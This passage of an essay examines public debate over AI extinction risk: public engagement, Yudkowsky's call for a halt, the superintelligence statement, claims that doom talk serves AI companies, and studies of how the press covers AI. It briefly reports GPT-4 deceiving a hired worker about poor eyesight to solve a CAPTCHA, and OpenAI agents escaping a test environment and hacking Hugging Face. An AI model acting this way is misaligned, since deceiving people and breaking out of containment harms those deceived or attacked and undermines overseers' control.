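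Engaging the public early also changes which questions get asked. Wilsdon and Willis cite researchers at Lancaster University who compared public attitudes to GM and to information technology. Policymakers tended to ask what the risks were. The public also asked what unforeseen effects there might be, who would take responsibility for them, and whether those people could be trusted. Wilsdon and Willis add the questions of who owns a technology, who benefits from it and what it is for. An expert committee can decide that a product is safe without asking whether anyone needs it. The same questions apply to superintelligence, because even if a machine obeyed its owners perfectly, everyone else would have to live with the owners' choices.

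Wilsdon and Willis distinguish three kinds of reason for engaging the public. Organisers have a normative reason if they think dialogue is right in a democracy, an instrumental reason if they want something from it, such as trust, and a substantive reason if they expect it to improve the decision. Wilsdon and Willis judged that the motives for GM Nation? were partly normative and definitely instrumental, but probably not substantive. In its 2004 science strategy, the government promised early debate partly to prevent public scepticism from holding back new technologies. People who fear AI bans might favour engagement for the same reason, hoping to calm the public. Wilsdon and Willis warn that this can backfire, because participants want to know that their views will affect the outcome.

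Early debate doesn't have to end in prohibition. Britain began discussing human embryology in the 1980s, through a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, and the discussion kept pace with the science. Many people thought it had worked where the GM debate had failed. Timing may not explain the whole difference, though, because infertile couples could see what embryo research offered them, while few shoppers saw any benefit in GM food.

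Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and democracy at Harvard, argued in *Technologies of Humility* (2003) that policymakers need methods for assessing what they do not know. She proposed examining four things: framing (how people have defined the problem), vulnerability (who is likely to get hurt), distribution (who gains and who loses) and learning (what people conclude from experience). Her approach suits the Singularity better than ordinary risk assessment does. If Vinge was right that nobody can see past that point, experts cannot calculate the odds of what lies beyond it, but citizens can still ask who would be most exposed if things went wrong.

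People outside the AI industry can judge what they want from AI and which risks they will accept, even if only insiders understand what it can do. Some people in the industry think outsiders have little to contribute. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told NBC in 2023 that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible". Stilgoe (2024), in *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens’ assemblies can help*, replied that if AI is the next industrial revolution, as Schmidt believes, it is too important to leave to technology companies.

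Some companies have asked the public for advice. OpenAI funded pilot projects it called "Democratic Inputs to AI". Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans to help shape a set of principles for AI. According to Stilgoe, participants voted on statements such as "the AI should not be toxic" and could add their own. Such statements are about how a product should behave, not whether anyone should build more powerful systems. Governments have consulted people too, but *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of formal consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia, argues that policymakers are "not really listening" to what citizens tell them about AI.

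According to *Uncertainties about public engagement*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, the think tank Demos's next report on the subject was much less certain in tone than its 2004 pamphlet. The principle that people should have a say still holds despite these doubts, but nobody has a dependable way to give them one.

### The use of a good story

Early engagement is difficult in practice because most people won't come to a meeting about a machine that does not exist. This is why Goode defends vivid stories about AI, even though he thinks much popular coverage of it is sensational and potentially misleading. He argues that public debate requires knowledge, but that knowledge isn't enough. AI is doubly abstract, because people have to grasp a technical subject and then imagine its future. They need "evocative stories" to catch their attention before they will think about the details.

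Sensational coverage is hard to tell from sound coverage, and even Goode dismissed as hype some alarm that was more reasonable than he thought. One of his examples was the reporting of the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, in 2018. He said that no driver, human or machine, could have stopped in time, and complained that reporters had played this down. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the car's system had detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash, and that the person employed to watch the road had been looking at a phone.

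Goode mainly objects that stories of the Singularity make the future look inevitable. Kurzweil's admirers and Musk's both tell people to prepare for superintelligence, which gives them little sense that they could choose another future. The stories also treat humanity as a single group. Goode wants people to ask which humans would thrive in such a future, and how much power the companies that own the technology would have. He adds that algorithms already cause harms such as racial profiling, but that these make a less gripping story than a new form of life.

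He wrote in 2018 that none of the prominent people warning about AI suggested it could simply be halted, but five years later one of them did. A call for a ban may frighten readers, but they also learn from it that they have a choice.

### Yudkowsky's appeal to outsiders

On 29 March 2023 Time published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He had refused to sign that month's open letter for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He argued that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human machine care about people, and that one that didn't would most likely kill everyone. In his view, people could not learn from the first failure, as engineers usually do, because nobody would survive it.

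Yudkowsky wrote for a general magazine because he wanted the rest of humanity to step in. Many researchers privately expect a catastrophe, he wrote, but think they might as well continue because others would carry on if they quit. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone might be better off if all the researchers stopped, but no one achieves much by stopping alone. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first hear of the danger, they say "maybe we should not build AGI, then" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do). He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years, and thought that people who reacted like this deserved to hear how bad things were.

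He used the language of the democratic argument for a protective purpose, since he had already decided what the public should conclude. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce the most powerful models, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, a legal limit on computing power would fall as programmers learned to get the same results with less of it. Governments would track every graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used for training, and would be willing to bomb a rogue data center even at some risk of nuclear war.

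Some readers took this as a call for nuclear first strikes. Yudkowsky denied it in notes he added that week. He meant that allied countries should be ready to destroy such a data center by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He wrote that he had described the force openly because every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and people who think the policy isn't worth using force for should be able to say so. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

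Readers need not share his near-certainty of doom to favor waiting, according to one commenter on a copy of the Time article, who compared building AGI to taking a flight. Suppose a safe flight is worth 10 units to a passenger and dying is a loss of 1,000. If the chance of survival is *x*, the flight is worth taking only when 10*x* is greater than 1,000 × (1 − *x*), so *x* must be above about 99%. On those numbers, a 2% chance of extinction is enough reason to wait. The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If the benefit is 100 units, perhaps because AI would cure major diseases, the required chance of survival falls to about 91%.

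A modest risk of extinction can justify slowing AI development, but it takes a far larger risk to justify enforcing the slowdown with airstrikes. In a forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a commenter who was frightened of AGI but put the chance of doom below 20% called the article's plan "absolutely insane" because bombing Chinese data centers could start a nuclear war.

Such a strike also brings the democratic and protective arguments into conflict. No existing electorate includes everyone who might die. People in the country under attack would have had no vote on the treaty, but if their government built the machine, people everywhere else would bear the risk without a vote on whether to build it.

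The voluntary pause in recombinant DNA research is some evidence against the claim that developers never stop on their own. Wilsdon and Willis note that all eleven members of the committee that called for the pause were active in the field. But they were academics with little money at stake. Companies that compete for customers and investors have stronger reasons to continue.

### MIRI's plan to reach the public

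Yudkowsky came late to this kind of campaigning. In 2022 he challenged people who hoped to solve the problem through policy to start with the easier task of banning gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He later said he was still not very optimistic about policy, but "there is just nothing else left".

MIRI also shifted from technical research to persuasion. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Policymakers and their staff are the main audience. The public matters because elected politicians want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more people call for it.

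Several people advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, but the manager refused for three reasons. First, other groups already work by compromise, and many of their staff say in public a "watered-down version" of what they believe in private. Second, audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and notice when someone is manipulating them. Third, a shutdown is such a large demand that only the full message could motivate it. MIRI accepted that, in the short term, people might take it less seriously or stop inviting it.

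MIRI's critics Atkinson and Weiss-Blatt expect frightened politicians to do too much, while MIRI expects them to bargain a strong law down into "ineffective compromises". MIRI therefore also makes a smaller request, asking governments and laboratories to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the controls on computing power and the legal procedures they would need to halt dangerous development quickly. This could appeal to people who reject Yudkowsky's forecast, because these preparations would be much less disruptive than a halt.

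### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried to combine the two arguments in a single sentence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both broad scientific consensus that it will be developed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the supporters. By July 2026 the institute had counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

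The condition about scientists comes from the protective argument and the one about the public from the democratic argument. Because both must be met, the public could keep the prohibition in place even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, but could not lift it while scientists had doubts. A strict democrat might object to that limit, since voters are entitled to knowingly take risks that experts advise against. The signatories could answer that a majority has no right to risk the lives of everyone else, including people not yet born.

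In Hardin's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That reading is generous, since the text uses the word "prohibition". In practice the proposal would work like a pause with vague conditions for ending it. The signatories did not say how many scientists make a consensus, how to measure public buy-in, or which country's public would have to give it.

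Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that nobody developing these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK", and that the institute had done so, though it had polled only Americans. Politicians can learn from a poll what people think at the moment, but a poll doesn't give the public the chance to question experts and set the agenda that Wilsdon and Willis had in mind.

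According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the policy writer Dean Ball and others objected that the Statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that statements of consensus motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of a petition, but it leaves open whether a workable moratorium is possible.

### Replies to the fear of bans

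Supporters of openness have several answers to people who think that warnings will lead to harmful bans. One is that the public already hears about dangerous machines from films, viral videos of robots and celebrities who don't work on AI, and these will be its only sources if researchers say nothing. MIRI thinks many people who knew about the risk kept quiet for years or talked only to other insiders, and it asks them to start by talking to their friends and family. This is a reason to speak up, but not to make the warnings as frightening as possible.

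Another answer is about trust. Russell and Tegmark accused Atkinson of appearing to suggest that researchers should hide potential risks to humanity to protect their funding. If people discover a hidden risk, they may trust researchers less. In 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, British ministers announced a probable link between BSE, or mad cow disease, and a fatal brain disease in people. Wilsdon and Willis list BSE among the controversies that showed people questioning scientists more and trusting them less. Jasanoff argues that experts cannot restore trust by insisting on the authority of science, and should instead admit its limits and pay more attention to dissenting views.

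The damage may be narrower than this suggests. The Soft Machines post reports a British poll, taken after the BSE and GM disputes, in which 86% of people thought science made a good contribution to society, a higher share than before. People may stop trusting officials on one subject and still admire science. This is little comfort for AI companies, because they need the public's trust and would be the ones who had hidden the risk.

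The third answer is that restrictions are the purpose of the warning for MIRI and the signatories of the Statement, not the unfortunate side effect of fear that critics take them to be. The prospect of a ban is no objection to someone who wants one, but that person still has to show that the ban would work and would be worth what would be lost. MIRI accepts that the loss could be very great. It says that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic", and that it wants people to build them once they know how to do so safely.

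### Fear and the details of a law

Even if the danger is real, being afraid of it does little to help people write the rules. A reader alarmed by Yudkowsky's article still has no idea how much computing power the law should allow, how quickly that limit should fall, or what to do about the chips already in gaming computers. One commenter on the article raised that last problem and suspected that there were enough old processors to equip a training center. Frightened voters may also settle for whatever restriction is readily available. A ban on a disturbing chatbot would satisfy some of the demand for action without restricting the systems that worry MIRI.

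Supporters of public engagement partly answer this objection by proposing that citizens settle the aims and specialists draft the rules. People do not need to understand chips to say that they will not accept a one in a hundred chance of extinction, or that no company should decide the matter alone. But technical details can reverse a political decision without the public noticing. If specialists set the limit above anything a company plans to build, the law will not protect the public. Citizens would therefore have to stay involved after the first vote, even though most of the fear will have gone and the work will be dull.

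### False alarms

Commenters in the forum discussion of Yudkowsky's article also raised the objection that most divided people who share his concern. One wrote that if AI keeps advancing and nothing terrible happens for a few years, the public may decide that the doomsayers overreacted and ignore the next warning. Another thought the article would fail and the whole field would lose credibility with people who wanted both safety and the benefits of AI.

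Others thought the risk worth taking. One of them had shown the article to four friends who did not work on AI. The first friend struggled to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but favoured slowing down drastically because experts took the possibility seriously. The second wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. Four friends are too few to show how the public would react, but the second friend's response suggests that people might accept a warning and still think less of the person who gave it.

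The years since 2023 do not refute Yudkowsky, because he predicted only what would happen if someone built a sufficiently powerful machine under conditions like the present ones, and he gave no date. But he also quoted his partner's grief over a child's lost tooth and wrote that insiders feared such a child would not get the chance to grow up. Readers will probably remember that as a prediction about the next few years.

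A warning without a date is hard to discredit but also hard to check. MIRI believes that nobody can demonstrate the most worrying AI abilities until it is too late, so it asks the public to act on an argument before proof is possible. It does not make frightening demonstrations itself, but it supports people who test for earlier and weaker versions of those abilities. The results can give the public reason to become more or less afraid before the question is settled.

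## The case that doom stories serve the AI companies

Some critics think doom stories benefit AI companies, although people who fear bans and people who want to warn the public usually agree that such stories hurt the companies. The critics claim that the stories advertise the product, help established companies get rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and draw attention away from harms AI already does, such as discrimination, job loss and surveillance.

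Each claim has a strong form, in which executives spread fear on purpose, and a weak form, in which they may fully believe their warnings and still profit from the fear. Most of the more careful critics hold the weak form, while most replies address the strong one.

### Fear as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a scholar at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) applies the term to Coxon and Evan Hubinger. Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Seymour doesn't doubt that both men believe what they say. He argues that the danger makes their work seem maximally important and worth huge investment, and that it gives conscientious engineers a reason to keep building,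 because if they don't, someone worse will.

Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, makes the marketing claim more directly in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public at enormous valuations. He argues that such companies need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and that a technology that could wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

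Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and his findings fit the claim less well. Their themes included efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs, and some showed AI organising a book club or helping with a eulogy. So when the companies advertise to ordinary households, they try to make AI seem familiar. If doom sells AI, the buyers are more likely to be investors and large businesses. Investment has grown enormously since the pause letter of 2023, but the models have also become far more capable, so the growth doesn't show that fear attracted the money.

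There is some evidence that OpenAI exaggerated how independently one of its models acted. When the company released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a system card, which describes a model's training, tests and failures. OpenAI reported in the card that GPT-4 had got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), OpenAI left out the testers' prompts and interventions, which made the model seem more independent than it was. The article suggests that the company did this because such a story is "the best advertising money can't buy". The complaint about the omission is fair, but the omission is weak evidence of that motive, because system cards also describe failures that an advertiser would prefer to hide.

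### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it and warn that it could make AI rules worse at securing safety and transparency. Many people began to suspect AI companies of attempting it in 2023, after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the US government should license companies to train AI models. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* quotes Emad Mostaque, then head of OpenAI's rival Stability AI, as saying licences "are a kinda moat". A large company can easily pay for the lawyers and testing that a licence requires, while a start-up may not be able to.

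The suspicion returned in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of powerful models. Stoller (2026) argued in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that letting AI's builders decide how to govern it is a more immediate danger than the machines.

Sincere campaigners can help companies get such rules. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors were shut that day. The R Street Institute describes AI safety advocates as the Baptists. But anyone who applies the theory to AI also has to identify a bootlegger, meaning a company that would gain from a particular law.

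The best data on how the industry argues about regulation don't show it relying on warnings of doom. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, for signs of capture and for the arguments that people used to justify it. They found such arguments in 49 articles and sorted them into 11 types, none of which concerned extinction. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

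The Reuters sample ended in March 2025, well before the alarm of 2026, and the coding required a lot of judgement. The two coders marked exactly the same mechanisms of capture in only 21 articles before they discussed their disagreements. Even so, the companies mostly call regulation a burden, which is evidence against the idea that they want more of it.

### Distant catastrophe and present harm

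*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, made the distraction claim. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, and that this "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The capture view, by contrast, is that fear of such a machine gets companies the regulation they want. Both views can be true only if fear produces some rules, such as licences, and blocks others, such as rules on biased hiring software.

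In Scientific American, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accused AI companies of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". A group of ethicists argued that doomsayers and the reporters who invite them draw attention away from both the problems AI is causing now and its benefits, according to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*.

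*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI catastrophe and found the same neglect. Many of the papers speculated about conscious machines or calculated the probability of disaster, but almost none considered who owns the computers, what the companies want or what regulators might do. The review concludes that extinction is mostly a "wishful worry", a problem that would be nice to have compared with the real ones, and that the speculation hinders efforts to regulate present harms. Its findings support the complaint about neglect, but they cannot show that speculation hinders regulation, because the review covered academic papers and not regulators' decisions.

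Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, accuses "corporate-leaning institutes" of helping the industry spread speculation, which eager reporters then amplify. He sees no reason to believe that software built to pursue a fixed goal would develop the idea of domination on its own. Seymour similarly argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. This argument weakened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A hack causes the same problem for the website's owner whether or not the program that did it had real goals.

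In *Nature and the Machines*, a direct reply to Nature's editorial, Price and Connelly (2023) called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. This dismisses the distraction claim too quickly, because newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time. That claim depends on whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about other harms, which researchers have since tested in an experiment.

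### Whom reporters believed in September 2026

When Coxon's warning spread, critics of the industry were as angry with reporters as with the companies. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect magazine, the science writer Philip Ball complained that journalists had hardly questioned where the claims came from and had assumed that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks that the industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that these men now seem to believe it themselves.

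Reporters had relied on industry sources long before Coxon. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles about AI in which none of the 25 most-quoted people and organisations came from civil society. In another study, representatives of technology companies supplied 67% of the quotations in The New York Times' AI coverage, compared with 6% from civil society. The coverage described insiders as "experts" and outsiders as "sceptics".

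The technology writer Karl Bode was harsher. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he argued that doom talk helps companies overstate what their software can do, prepares the way for protectionist laws, distances executives from their bad decisions and distracts the public. He dismissed Coxon as a 27-year-old who had worked at Anthropic for only four months. But Coxon said he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is more experience than Bode suggested.

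Bode also attacked a claim Coxon had not made. Coxon had warned about self-improving superintelligence, which could be dangerous without being aware of anything. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) wrote that there was no evidence that software was about to gain "full human awareness" and kill people. Bode's own list of real threats included criminals using AI agents to develop biological weapons or attack a power grid, and he accepted that fear of automated hacking was largely genuine.

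Other journalists objected that Coxon had been too vague. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that Coxon had named no project to stop, no leader who should resign and no law to pass. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without evidence of specific negligence that anyone could correct, and predicted that this would lead to "terrible policy". Forlini was more sympathetic. She thought the public needed to hear from credible insiders, and that a warning with few details might make it easier for others to speak.

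Lorenz's prediction means that critics of the industry partly agree with people who fear bans. Both expect frightened politicians to write bad laws, but they disagree about which laws are bad. Bode expects laws that protect the big companies, while Atkinson feared laws that would slow them down. A vague warning could lead to either, because legislators who want to act may take a lobbyist's proposal if the person who frightened them offers none.

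### People with nothing to sell

In the fullest reply, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that experts who don't work for AI companies are just as worried as those who do. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, but corporate marketing seems unlikely to explain the result.

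Some of the people giving warnings have also given up money or risked losing it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Someone who wanted to profit from hype about Anthropic would have waited for those shares, though Coxon still had some financial interest because he held shares in OpenAI.

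The fear is also older than the companies. Good and Vinge wrote about the danger decades before OpenAI existed, and Alexander links to a 2013 discussion of it between Amodei and Yudkowsky, when Amodei did not work in technology. So executives did not invent the threat to sell a product. The weak form of the claim could still be true, because fear of the technology helped to create the companies. Seymour notes that OpenAI's founders justified starting it in 2015 partly by the danger of leaving the work to Google's DeepMind.

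A claim can be true even if it benefits the speaker. Smoke alarm companies profit from the fear of fire, but that isn't evidence of how often houses burn down. Price and Connelly advise people who decide about risk to ignore attacks on a whistleblower's motives unless they affect the credibility of the advice. They suggest a crude upper limit of about one in 10 million on the acceptable risk when the whole species is at stake, which is the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. Hubinger's estimate is a million times higher, so the danger would still matter even if he had overestimated it by a very large factor.

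### How to tell marketing from sincere alarm

Private statements are better evidence of sincerity than public ones, since nobody makes them to impress customers. In 2017, OpenAI's policy adviser gave its executives a presentation proposing a coalition of laboratories to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, according to the New Yorker, which Alexander quotes. The adviser, whom Amodei had hired, recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Sincere alarm and commercial ambition coexisted at OpenAI, so whether the warnings are sincere may depend on the executive.

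Lobbying on specific bills is another good test of a company's motives, because it shows which rules the company will accept. A company that uses fear only to sell its product should praise regulation in general but oppose any bill that would bind it. A company that wants protection from competitors should favour rules that small developers must also meet. A company that is really afraid should accept strict rules for itself even if its smaller rivals are exempt.

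California's SB 1047 came close to such a test in 2024. The bill would have required safety testing and made developers liable for catastrophic harm, but only for models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it offered big companies little protection from start-ups. OpenAI opposed it, a year after Altman had asked for licences, and said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. OpenAI's position fits the marketing claim, though a company could sincerely prefer federal law. Anthropic acted more like a worried company, although it accepted the bill only after getting some of the changes it wanted.

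In 2025 Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped form a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote what Birhane and colleagues call "industry-friendly policies". Backers who hoped that public fear would bring strict licensing rules would be unlikely to fund such a campaign.

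## How frightening the coverage is

Researchers who have counted the frightening stories about AI in the press found fewer than people in the debate tend to assume, at least up to 2024. Most of those people believe there are a great many, whether they fear bans, want the public warned or think talk of doom is a sales pitch.

Tone, prominence and accuracy are easy to confuse in this dispute. A story's tone is how hopeful or fearful it sounds. Its prominence depends on where editors place it and how many similar stories they publish. It is accurate if the facts are right and the danger is as large as the reporter makes out. A cheerful front-page story about an AI doctor, for example, may be inaccurate. The claim that the press exaggerates the danger of AI is about accuracy, but most researchers have measured tone or prominence instead, because they can count alarming words without deciding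 whether the alarm is justified.

### How a program scores a headline

Many of these studies cover more text than researchers could read, so the researchers use sentiment analysis, in which a program scores the tone of a text. The simplest programs look up each word's value in a dictionary and add up the values. Suppose the dictionary gives "cancer" −3, "poorest" −2 and every other word zero. An October 2022 headline from the Spanish newspaper El País, "Artificial intelligence to detect breast cancer in the poorest women", would score −5, although most readers would probably think it good news. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, use this headline to show the limits of automated scoring, and think that even a person might find it ambiguous.

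Newer programs either learn from examples that people have labelled or are language models that researchers instruct in plain English. They take some account of context, and researchers can check them against human readers. According to *Trends in the psychedelic renaissance*, a study of press coverage of psychedelic drugs, a language model's scores closely matched the average of 29 human raters and were more consistent than the raters' own.

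Random mistakes roughly cancel out in a large sample, but the mistake about the cancer headline is systematic, because nearly every story about medical AI mentions a disease. A dictionary program would therefore make a hopeful part of the coverage look bleak year after year.

Even a perfect measure of an article's tone would not show what its writer expects from AI. A furious article about a hospital that is too slow to adopt AI is negative in tone but optimistic about the technology. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) measured optimism and pessimism by paying people to read the news, because they say ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture either.

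### Coverage before ChatGPT

Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three online workers read each paragraph, rated its outlook on a five-point scale, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed, including a good and a bad Singularity. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years. Both kinds became much more common from late 2009, soon after the Times ran a front-page story about the AAAI panel that Horvitz had commissioned.

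The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level, and "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI articles in 2010–15. But the workers found only 231 mentions of this fear in 30 years, about eight a year, and Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs marked for a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth did not express that concern.

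An article can also mention a fear without endorsing it. One of Fast and Horvitz's examples of the fear of losing control comes from the 2009 article, although most of the panel did not share that fear. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit comments to see whether the trend went beyond one newspaper. The fear rose there too between 2010 and 2015, though Reddit's users may have been reacting to the same news.

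Garvey and Maskal (2020) suspected that scientists were wrong to blame public worry about AI on the press and its supposed habit of using pictures of the Terminator. They ran Google's sentiment tool on news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the belief that coverage was mostly negative. Sanguinetti and Palomo list this study among several that found mostly positive coverage. Google's tool, like other sentiment tools, can misread headlines, but Fast and Horvitz had reached a similar result with human readers.

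Companies supplied much of the good news. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to sex robots. A third relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Elon Musk, then the best-known person warning of an AI catastrophe, appeared in 12%. Reporters seldom asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company said it would solve.

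### Headlines after ChatGPT

Newspaper headlines about AI became more negative after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo collected 1,682 headlines from the six months before the release and the six months after it, using one national and one regional newspaper from each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. The number of headlines rose from 273 before the release to 1,409 after it. Negative sentiment in them rose by 59%, and positive sentiment fell by 26%.

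They also built an index of "AI anxiety" from nine features of each headline, because they distrusted a simple split into positive and negative. A headline scored higher if, for example, it had AI as its grammatical subject, gave AI a human action, was about an uncertain future, or mentioned a threat such as AI escaping control. It scored lower if it named real people and places. After the release of ChatGPT, the index rose by 10.6% overall, falling by 6.8% in the national papers and rising by 61.4% in the regional ones.

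Some of the regional increase comes from a change in which papers supplied the headlines. La Voz de Galicia, the calmest of the ten, published 79 headlines before ChatGPT. Judging by the growth rates that Sanguinetti and Palomo report, its share of the regional total then fell from about three-quarters to about a third. The Manchester Evening News, the most anxious of the ten, had written little about AI before ChatGPT and published 27 times as much afterwards. The regional average would therefore have risen even if every paper had kept its old style. The papers also changed, by 16% in Manchester and 59% at La Voz.

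The index also measures style more than fear. A headline such as "Will AI help you sleep?" would gain points because AI is the subject, the verb is in the future tense, it addresses the reader as "you" and the words are easy. The features are only loosely related to one another. Their combined reliability was 0.587, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want.

Other studies of headlines found less positive coverage. *The guarded engagement loop* summarises a large study of global news in which most AI headlines were neutral, but negative ones outnumbered positive ones. In the Global North, roughly the richer countries, about 24% were negative. This may differ from Sanguinetti and Palomo's result partly because one of their main tools had no neutral category, so it had to label neutral announcements as positive or negative.

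Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) come closest to the critics' view. They analysed nearly 70,000 headlines about AI and argue that alarmist language in the news contributes to public fear out of proportion to what AI can do. Headlines can show how often editors use such language, but not how readers respond to it.

Headlines in general have also become gloomier. Rozado's *The Increasing Negativity and Emotionality of News Media Headlines* describes an automated study of 23 million headlines published between 2000 and 2019 by 47 news outlets popular in the United States. Negative headlines and headlines expressing fear both became more common, according to the full paper, *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*. A headline about AI from 2023 may therefore be darker than one from 2003 for reasons unrelated to AI. To show that editors treat AI as especially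 frightening, researchers would have to compare headlines about AI with headlines about other subjects from the same years.

Average tone can also hide changes in coverage. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of Wired magazine in which positive and negative feeling about AI both became stronger over time. In such a case, the average might hardly move even though readers were seeing more frightening articles.

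### How many stories concern extinction

A negative headline about AI may be about cheating in schools, so tone alone is weak evidence of how the press covers the Singularity. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted the specific dangers that reporters described. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, list the negative effects each article mentioned and sort them into categories.

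The model found negative effects in 16,312 articles. About half of these (50.6%) covered risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third (32.9%) covered legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.24%, or about 1,180 articles, which is 2.8% of the full sample. This category included human extinction, loss of control over AI and AI that works against human interests.

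GPT-4o made many mistakes in the sorting. The researchers kept only categories in which it had found at least 70% of the examples human coders found, and in some of those the coders disagreed with more than a third of its labels. Missed cases and false positives can partly cancel out. If the model found 70% of the real cases of existential risk, and 65% of the cases it reported were real, the true figure would be 7.24% × 0.65 ÷ 0.70, or about 6.7%.

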